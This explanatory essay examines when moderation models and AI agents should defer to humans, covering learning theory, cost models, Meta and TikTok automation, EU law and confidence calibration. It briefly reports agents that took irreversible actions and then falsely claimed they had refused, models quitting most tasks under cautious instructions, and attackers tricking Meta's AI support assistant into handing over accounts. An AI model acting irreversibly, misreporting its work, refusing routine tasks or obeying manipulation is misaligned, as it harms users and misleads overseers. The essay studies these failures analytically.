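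Realistic rules can take just as many questions to learn without guessing. Suppose a post breaks a policy only if it has every feature on an unknown list drawn from 40 possible features, such as naming a person and mentioning a weapon. Li and colleagues' results imply that a learner that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that never guesses may need on the order of a million questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the requirement of absolute certainty "excessively strong" for this reason.

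### Agents that plan for the worst case

The algorithms above ask whenever any remaining rule gives a different answer, however unlikely that rule is. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that ignores the least likely possibilities. The agent has a large set of models of how the world might work, each with a probability that it updates as evidence arrives. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

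The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its next action. To decide, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan might be worth nothing.

The new expression from the previous section has a 5% chance of being an insult, and Chow's rule never asks about it. A pessimist that considers 90% of its belief ignores the possibility of an insult and doesn't ask either. A pessimist that considers 99% has to include that possibility. If the expression is an insult, leaving the post up is wrong 90% of the time, so this pessimist asks.

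Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes something that has never happened before, except when the mentor chooses the action. This second result covers disasters that the designers didn't think of.

The proof uses an imaginary world for each possible disaster. This world is identical to the real one until the disaster happens, after which the agent never gets any reward again. If the disaster has never happened, nothing the agent has seen can count against this world. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include it, any action that leads to the disaster has zero value in the worst case, so the agent chooses a different action or defers.

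The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the agent causes the unprecedented event is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of belief it considers and w is the probability it first gave to the imaginary world. If w is one in a thousand, keeping that limit at 1% requires a β of 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent cannot be computed except with very simple sets of models. They have no estimate of how long the agent takes to stop asking. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

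### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor's help

Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't require reasoning about every possible world. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that moment, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of never causing a catastrophe. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

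If an agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, there are settings in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof of this impossibility result divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections.

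Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, and these small risks add up, so its chance of getting through all million decisions safely is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that the agent can avoid this under certain conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known family of rules that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For some families, the inputs also have to be somewhat spread out rather than chosen exactly by an adversary. In addition, the right action for one case must be nearly as safe in similar cases, which they call local generalization:

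loss of safety from reusing an answer ≤ L × distance between the two cases

In this formula, L is a constant that limits how quickly the risk can grow as cases become less alike. Without a condition like this, one mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that even a simple family of rules can then be impossible to learn safely. The guarantee is also not much use unless the mentor is almost always safe, because it only ensures that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Where no such mentor exists, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application.

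The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight, lowers the weights of rules whose choices differ from the mentor's, and usually follows a rule chosen according to the weights. Before acting, it looks for a similar past case in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and it asks the mentor if no case is close enough. Learning the weights limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of decisions grows, the algorithm's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero.

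This result covers safety alone, which an agent can sometimes achieve by doing nothing useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended it to an agent that must also earn a high reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same position and makes every decision, so an agent that ruins its prospects with its first action gets no credit for doing as well as it can afterwards. Under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

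Rarer questions may still be very frequent. Their number depends on how many dimensions, or separate measurements, are needed to describe a case. Ignoring constant factors, the 2025 paper's formula gives about 32,000 questions per million decisions with one dimension, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. Text classifiers often use hundreds of dimensions to describe a post.

The bound on the risk of catastrophe also improves slowly. With ten dimensions, its main term doesn't start to fall until the agent has made about 3.6 billion decisions, which would take the hypothetical platform almost ten years. These are upper bounds, so an agent might do better in practice. But Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a case is.

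### Why nearly every post leaves some doubt

The algorithms that never guess assume that the true rule is on their list and that every label is right. Neither assumption holds in moderation. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. If one reviewer's answer is wrong, the learner eliminates the true rule. If the remaining rules then agree on a wrong answer, there is no sign of doubt, and the learner gives that answer without asking. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) concludes that strategies of this kind aren't viable when labels may be noisy.

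Researchers have weakened the goal to allow for noise. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, require only that the model match the best available rule on the cases it decides, even if that rule is sometimes wrong. Their strategy is too hard to compute exactly, so they use an approximation. Li and colleagues let the learner predict a probability instead of an outcome. By their formula, 738 tosses of a biased coin are enough to estimate its chance of heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. In the same way, a platform could learn that 30% of comments with a certain wording are insults without knowing which ones.

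A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. So for nearly any new post, two networks can fit all the training data yet disagree on whether the post is harmful. If every such disagreement is a reason to ask, coverage is zero, as with the two arcs. Using a single network doesn't solve this, because a softmax never gives any label a share of exactly 100%.

An operator therefore has to decide which doubts are small enough to ignore. Cohen and Hutter set the share of belief the agent considers, and Plaut and colleagues set the distance at which a case counts as unfamiliar. Either choice makes the policy a strict threshold, which can still send reviewers far more cases than they can read.

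### Asking about every post on the illustrative platform

Suppose the hypothetical platform takes the policy literally and defers every post. Even with perfect reviewers, this costs 100,000 units a day, compared with 19,000 for the threshold rule and 29,000 for never asking. The platform would therefore do better without any reviewers.

The platform also couldn't carry out the policy. Its reviewers can handle 40,000 posts a day, so the backlog would grow by 960,000 posts daily. At the end of the first day, a new post would wait 24 days if reviewers took posts in order. To keep up, the platform would need 25 times as many reviewers.

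A higher error cost strengthens the case for asking, but only if the reviewers are accurate enough. The table assumes that the platform has hired enough reviewers and that the fallible ones have the same error rates as before.

| Policy | Daily loss if an error costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 29,000 | 290,000 | 2,900,000 |
| Ask about B and C, perfect reviewers | 19,000 | 100,000 | 910,000 |
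| Ask about everything, perfect reviewers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Ask about B and C, fallible reviewers | 27,600 | 186,000 | 1,770,000 |
| Ask about everything, fallible reviewers | 117,600 | 276,000 | 1,860,000 |

In group A, every 100 reviews by a perfect reviewer cost 10 units and prevent one error. Asking about this group is therefore worthwhile only if an error costs more than 10 units. If an error costs 100 units, asking about everything costs about a ninth as much as asking only about groups B and C.

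The fallible reviewers make as many mistakes in group A as the model does, so reviewing the group does not reduce the number of errors and adds 90,000 units a day, however high the cost of an error. The result would be even worse if reviewers stopped reading carefully after hundreds of harmless posts.

### Reserving the rule for actions that cannot be undone

Defenders of the policy mostly have rarer and more serious decisions in mind. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency. A platform could similarly let its model make reversible decisions alone and require it to ask before a few permanent ones.

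Suppose the hypothetical platform's model also decides to erase 200 accounts a day. It is wrong about 2% of them, and each wrongful erasure costs 100 units. Acting alone, the model makes 4 wrongful erasures a day, which cost 400 units. Reviewing all 200 cases costs 20 units and takes 0.5% of the reviewers' time. The review is worthwhile as long as the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 1.9% of these cases. Here a mistake costs enough to justify asking every time, even if the model is 98% confident in each decision.

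The model has to ask before it acts, but AI agents that use software tools don't always do so. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether such agents recognise when they shouldn't act, gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that the seat is available before cancelling. Some of the agents tested took an irreversible action first and then reported that they had refused the task. Operators can have the software block permanent actions until a person approves them, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

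While a case waits for an answer, the system also needs a safe default, an action that causes little harm and can be reversed. A platform can suspend an account and keep its data until someone decides whether to erase it. An agent can stop and explain what information it needs.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested stopping as a default with 12 language models on 144 tasks that involved simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent must realise it may have the wrong person. The strictest instructions were to quit if the model could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

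These models scored an average of 0.40 points higher for safety, on a scale from 0 to 3, than models that had no instructions about quitting, and only 0.03 points lower for helpfulness. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Merely telling the models that they could quit raised safety much less, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act".

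The small loss of helpfulness probably understates the loss in ordinary use. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and risky, and the simulator was designed to make the models fail, so there was usually good reason to stop. The experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make a model abandon a routine task. Even on these tasks the loss wasn't always small, since GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

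Some situations have no safe default. Bonagiri and colleagues mention a system administrator handling a security incident, when most available actions may carry significant risk. The hypothetical social media platform has a milder version of this problem. If it hid every post until a reviewer approved it, 96% of the first day's posts would still be hidden at midnight. If it left them all up, most people would see a harmful post before any reviewer did. A default works best when few cases are waiting and the delay is short, which is another reason to limit the rule to a small class of actions.

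Defenders also expect the model to ask fewer questions as it learns. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of past decisions, so that the agent needn't ask about every kind of case from the beginning. A platform could start with old rulings on account erasures, and after a few thousand of them, most new cases might resemble one a reviewer has already decided. However, the proof assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same case, which stops being true when a platform changes its rules.

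## The view that the model should decide nearly everything

Every argument for asking a person depends on people judging some cases better than the model does. Under the rule for fallible experts, the model defers when the expert's advantage, e − q, is larger than the review cost. If the model is right at least as often as reviewers on every kind of post, it should never ask, even if reviews are free. Deferring routinely would then add mistakes as well as expense.

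Some social media platforms now act as though much of moderation is close to this point. Accuracy is only part of the case for automation. A model can also work in languages for which a platform has few reviewers, and nobody has to look at the posts it decides. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator whose job included watching videos of rape, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes replacing moderators with AI, accepts that sparing people such material is the main benefit of automation, but notes that the workers who train the models face similar material.

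### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is the clearest example. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a plan to reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate and keep experts for the most sensitive and difficult ones. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors.

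In early tests, these systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, and they cut user reports about impersonators of the most targeted celebrities by more than 80%. Meta also said that the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages.

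Only the solicitation result compares the AI's mistakes with people's. The login figure counts the scams the system stopped but not any legitimate activity it blocked, and a fall in user reports is an indirect measure of impersonation.

Meta still describes people as central to its approach. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and introduces the system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. People continue to write the policies, train the models and check their performance. They also make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to law enforcement. A human decision on an account is therefore guaranteed only on appeal, after Meta has disabled it.

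*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June 2026. According to the summary, large language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The 90% figure refers to review work, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives it as a share of staff.

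The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality instead. It said that in its tests the language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

### What the test results leave out

Meta repeated those two figures in November 2026, and they are its main evidence that the model should decide. Neither its March announcements nor its November statement describes the posts in the tests, how Meta established the right answers, or how the results varied by language. The March announcements give separate results for three policy areas, while the later figures are averages.

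The 13% is a relative figure, so its importance depends on how often reviewers are wrong. If reviewers misjudge 2% of posts, the model misjudges about 1.7%. In group C on the hypothetical platform, reviewers misjudge 35% and the model about 30%, so neither is reliable.

A model can also make fewer mistakes than reviewers on average but more on some groups of posts. Suppose 90% of the posts in a test are in English and reviewers misjudge 10% of posts in every language. A model that misjudges 8% of the English posts and 15% of the others has an overall error rate of 8.7%. It makes 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, but 50% more on posts that aren't in English.

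The source of the right answers matters because people disagree about many posts. If Meta took those answers from its most experienced reviewers, a model could beat ordinary reviewers by imitating the experienced ones, including their mistakes. According to heise, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so results from one model may not apply to its replacement.

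Meta compared a model working alone with people working alone. An operator considering full automation also needs to compare the model alone with a model that passes some posts to people, which even a complete set of Meta's results would not include. This combination can do better than either alone if people are better than the model on the posts it passes on.

Meta publishes one measure of its whole system, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed posts to estimate it, and that a third person may settle disagreements between two labellers. A platform that wants the model to decide nearly everything therefore still needs people to find out how often the model is wrong.

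Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, compared with just over 90% and 87% in the third quarter of 2025. Instagram's improvement coincided with the introduction of the new systems, but these figures don't separate the systems' effect from that of other changes.

On the hypothetical platform, having people check every removal would lose a little money. At 91% precision, a perfect reviewer would prevent 0.09 errors per removal checked, but each review costs as much as 0.1 errors. This supports the case for automation, though checking only the removals most likely to be wrong could still save money. The mistakes are also numerous. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2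 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

Precision doesn't account for harmful posts that stay up, so Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, and Meta credits language models. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that AI would begin to help measure prevalence in the next reports, so a change in measurement may explain part of the fall.

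With automation, one fault can also affect many posts or accounts at once. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. In another incident, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson. A human reviewer can repeat a mistake all day, but thousands of reviewers are unlikely to start making the same mistake at the same time.

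### TikTok and the European figures

TikTok already removes most violating content without asking anyone. Elton reports that the company took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

Platforms must publish more detailed figures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate. With 112 million total removals, these rates imply about 2.5 million mistaken automated removals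 in six months.

The lower figure doesn't show that TikTok's accuracy fell, because it covers only automated decisions and the second report counted comments for the first time. TikTok's 97.6% and Meta's 91% may not be comparable either, because the companies may define a correct decision differently.

Common reporting rules have not solved this problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's standard format, along with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions from eight platforms. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. The paper also cites earlier studies in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not describe the decisions as fully automated in their individual records.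 If a platform's reports and records conflict about whether a person took part, outsiders can't use them to compare the accuracy of people and models.

### Objections from employees and from EFF

In November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts they should have left up. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that the employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to get a complicated case to someone who could help.

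Meta replied that its rules are the same for everyone, that claims of politically motivated enforcement are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also cited its test averages.

The employees' accounts can't establish an error rate, since staff hear about failures more than successes. But the accounts are compatible with Meta's averages, because the employees complain about nuanced posts and posts in languages other than English, and a model can do badly on both and still beat reviewers overall.

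Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts are weak evidence about Meta's new AI systems because they include only the cases the group recorded and don't separate the systems' decisions from others.

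EFF's main argument is about accountability, and it would apply even if Meta's averages were right. In two articles from July 2026, EFF accepts that companies will keep using AI to moderate and asks under what conditions they should. A user whose post disappears needs to know whether a machine made the decision and needs a way to explain the context. EFF therefore recommends that people decide appeals promptly and that companies regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data. It also wants automation to help moderators rather than replace them, for example by choosing which posts they should see first.

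Some of EFF's evidence that automated systems fail in certain languages is old. EFF cites leaked documents reporting that Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Those tools predate current language models, which may do much better. The audits EFF proposes would show whether they do.

### Asking a stronger model first

A model that is unsure about a post can pass it to a stronger model before asking a person. The stronger model costs more to run than the first but far less than a reviewer. The rule for deferral stays the same, with e as the stronger model's chance of being right and c as the cost of running it. Meta appears to do something like this when it uses language models to handle requests that would have gone to reviewers.

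Suppose the hypothetical platform can use a stronger model for 0.002 units per post, or 0.4 cents. The model misjudges 0.5% of posts in group A, 5% in B and 38% in C. The reviewers' error rates are still 1%, 2% and 35%, and the platform has hired enough of them.

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Cost of checks | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model decides everything | 29,000 | 0 | 29,000 |
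| Reviewers decide group B | 18,600 | 8,000 | 26,600 |
| The stronger model decides B and C | 20,600 | 200 | 20,800 |
| The stronger model decides everything | 16,100 | 2,000 | 18,100 |

The stronger model is less accurate than the reviewers on group B, but using it costs much less overall. Its cost is also low enough to justify checking group A, where reviewers were never worth their cost. With the stronger model in place, sending all of B to reviewers would prevent only 0.03 errors per review, well below the 0.1 that a review costs.

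A few reviews may still be worthwhile. Suppose the stronger model can flag 5,000 doubtful posts that include half of its 4,000 mistakes in group B, and reviewers misjudge a tenth of the 5,000. Sending these posts to reviewers prevents 1,500 errors for 500 units and reduces the daily loss to 17,100. Reviewers then see 0.5% of all posts, close to what supporters of automation propose.

The figures assume that the stronger model corrects many of the first model's mistakes. It may not if both learned from the same labels, and it cannot recover context that neither model receives, such as the rest of a thread. Selective feedback may also shrink the saving over time, since a platform that stops asking people gets no new rulings to train either model on.

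### Letting users ask for a person

The other substitute is an appeal, where the model acts at once and a person reviews the case only if someone objects. This is deferral after the fact, and the affected user, instead of the model, decides when to ask. Users often have information the model lacks, such as what they meant and whom they were addressing.

Suppose a wrongful removal does harm L if nobody reverses it. A share a of wrongly removed posts lead to an appeal, reviewers judge a share e of those appeals correctly, and a share h of the harm happens before they respond. Then:

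expected harm of a wrongful removal = L × (1 − a × e × (1 − h))

If 30% of these users appeal, reviewers are right 98% of the time, and a quarter of the harm has already happened, appeals remove only 22% of the harm. The low appeal rate limits the benefit much more than reviewers' errors do.

Appeals can still be an efficient use of reviewers' time. Suppose the hypothetical platform's original model removes 30,000 of the 80,000 posts in group B, 6,000 of them wrongly, and leaves up 6,000 that it should have removed. If users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 10% of the correct ones, reviewers receive 4,200 cases.

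| Use of reviewers | Reviews | Harm prevented | Cost of reviews | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide all of group B first | 80,000 | 10,400 | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Decide appeals from group B | 4,200 | 1,275 | 420 | 855 |

An appeal saves a net average of 0.20 units, compared with 0.03 for a review in advance, so a platform with few reviewers does better to start with appeals. But appeals don't correct the 4,200 wrongful removals that nobody contested or any of the 6,000 harmful posts that stayed up.

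Real users win many appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30%. This doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. It also doesn't show how many wronged users gave up.

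Harmful posts that stay up are harder to catch through appeals. The author has no reason to complain, and the people the post harms may never see it. A scam's victims may not recognise it until they have lost money. Somebody has to find the post, report it and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it.

Organisations do some of this work. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that handles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 removals it was able to review, and in 63% of more than 2,100 cases where the platform had left a post up. Three civil society groups brought over 1,000 of the cases about posts left up. One of them, digiQ, submitted posts containing hate speech in Slovak, most of which automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed.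 The centre ruled against the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed.

People chose to bring these disputes, so the cases don't show how often platforms are wrong overall. They also don't indicate whether a person or a model made the original decision. They are still evidence that many errors remain after a platform has considered a report. The remedy is also slow and weak, because a decision took 65 days on average and platforms don't have to follow it.

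Meta doesn't allow appeals in cases of extreme safety concerns. Users who can appeal may still not get a real second review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, whose family ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and rejected the appeal a week later. Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all the information and that she could not request another review.

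Meta said its older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. That defends the new models' accuracy, but an appeal can't fully correct a mistake once a platform has erased the data. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, platforms cannot fully automate appeals. Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, apart from most small businesses, to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove or demote content, suspend an account or restrict their ability to earn money on the grounds that content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

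Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This rule covers only the complaint, so it allows a model to make the original decision alone. "Supervision" may also require less than a fresh decision by a person, so a platform could argue that a model may propose the answer as long as qualified staff oversee the process.

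Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can apply to the original decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.

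Removing a single comment will rarely be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Closing an account that provides someone's income is more likely to qualify, and a person must then take a real part in the decision unless an exception applies. One exception is when the platform can show that automated enforcement is necessary for its contract with users. In that case, Article 22 only entitles the user to ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

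The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so the DSA covers their complaint. Constantin describes the appeal as automated, although Meta had said in March that people would make the final decision on such appeals. The decision fell short of Article 20(6) if no qualified person supervised it. Even if one did, the DSA lets users take the dispute to an outside body like Appeals Centre Europe. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta had supplied the content needed for review in fewer than 100 of them.

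## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

Appeals correct a mistake only after someone notices it. If a model asks an expert when its confidence is low, the expert can catch the mistake before it does harm, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Operators therefore have to check both the calibration and the ranking of the model's confidence, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

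### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Ranking is the extent to which wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *ConfTuner* (2025) reports alongside calibration error. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 when it separates them perfectly. If the hypothetical platform's model reports 99% confidence in group A, 85% in B and 60% in C, its calibration error is zero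 and its AUROC is 0.81. The 9,000 errors in group A lower the AUROC because they have the same confidence as 891,000 right answers.

Now compare two other models that are also right on 97.1% of posts:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 98% | 1.9 points | 1 |

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that a constant confidence score gives no useful order for abstaining. The overconfident model ranks posts perfectly by their chance of error but understates that chance. Neither model's reported chance of error ever reaches 10%, so under the platform's threshold both decide every post and lose 29,000 units a day.

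An operator with some labelled posts could correct for the overconfident model by deferring every post on which its confidence is below 98.5%. Reviewers would then get all 29,000 posts the model got wrong and none it got right, and if they made no mistakes the loss would fall to 2,900. No cut-off helps with the constant model. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor ranking, which requires a better signal.

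### How a calibration error changes the number of reviews

The platform's costs set its threshold at 10%, so using a model that overestimates or underestimates its chance of error has the same effect as moving the threshold. The table shows this effect when reviewers are always right.

| Stated chance of error in A, B and C | Calibration error | Posts deferred | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
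| 1%, 15%, 40% (correct) | 0 | 100,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.5%, 7.5%, 20% | 1.5 points | 20,000 | 23,000 |
| 9%, 15%, 40% | 7.2 points | 100,000 | 19,000 |
| 11%, 15%, 40% | 9 points | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A model that estimates every chance of error at half its true value stops deferring group B, which cuts the number of reviews by 80%, even though its calibration error is only 1.5 points. A model that estimates group A's chance of error at 9% instead of 1% has a much larger calibration error but still makes exactly the right decisions. Raising that estimate from 9% to 11% would make the model defer group A, adding 900,000 reviews a day.

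Calibration error averages over all posts, but only confidence errors that move a post across the threshold affect deferral. An operator therefore learns more from the model's accuracy on posts with confidence near 90% than from its overall calibration error. With the fallible reviewers described earlier, the model that reports half its true chance of error would lose 30,000 units a day, more than if it never asked.

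### Four sources of confidence in a language model

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which outputs a probability for each label, a language model outputs text, so the operator has to get a confidence figure some other way. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) compares three confidence signals and a hybrid of two of them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the prompt asks for 1 when a post breaks the rules and 0 when it doesn't, the token probability of the chosen digit can serve as the model's confidence.

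Stated confidence is simpler, because the operator asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works even if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

Agreement is the share of answers that match when the operator asks the model the same question several times, as in the experiments with the Qwen models. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and all ten can contain the same mistake.

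A trained error predictor is a second model, usually small, that learns to predict when the first model is wrong. It can combine all the other signals or use the first model's internal activations. Unlike the other signals, it needs labelled examples to learn from.

One variant of the token-probability method is to ask the model to check its own answer and use the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a standard prompt, the variant reduced the calibration error of Phi-2, a small model, from 13 points to 6. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the error fell only from 38 points to 34.

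### Which signals identify the errors

A small model's stated confidence can be a very poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, which was right on 57% of the questions but reported confidence at the top of the scale on 98% of them. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.70 and a predictor trained on the model's activations reached 0.81, so both contained more information about the model's errors than its stated confidence did.

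Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared signals on three sets of mathematics problems. With the largest number of samples per question, stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.81, agreement between samples 0.79 and a combination of the two 0.88. These results may not carry over to moderation, where questions often lack the definite answers that mathematics problems have.

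The most direct evidence for content moderation comes from *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Zefr, a company whose business includes content moderation. They trained an error predictor on token probabilities, stated confidence, and whether the model answered that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy didn't cover the case. These two answers could also help with routing, since a case with inconclusive evidence, such as a missing transcript, needs a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy needs a new rule.

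On 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, the predictor ranked errors better than token probabilities alone for all seven language models tested. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 for GPT-4o. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, AUROC improved for only three of nine models, and it fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The predictor had about 800 training examples for the videos, compared with 3,500 for the texts, which may partly explain the weaker video results. All these language models are now at least a generation old.

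The GPT-4o result also shows that the number of decisions sent to reviewers depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. On a test set of about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong, the trained predictor sent 151 decisions to reviewers and token probabilities sent 275. The two ranked errors almost equally well, so most of the difference came from where the cut-off fell.

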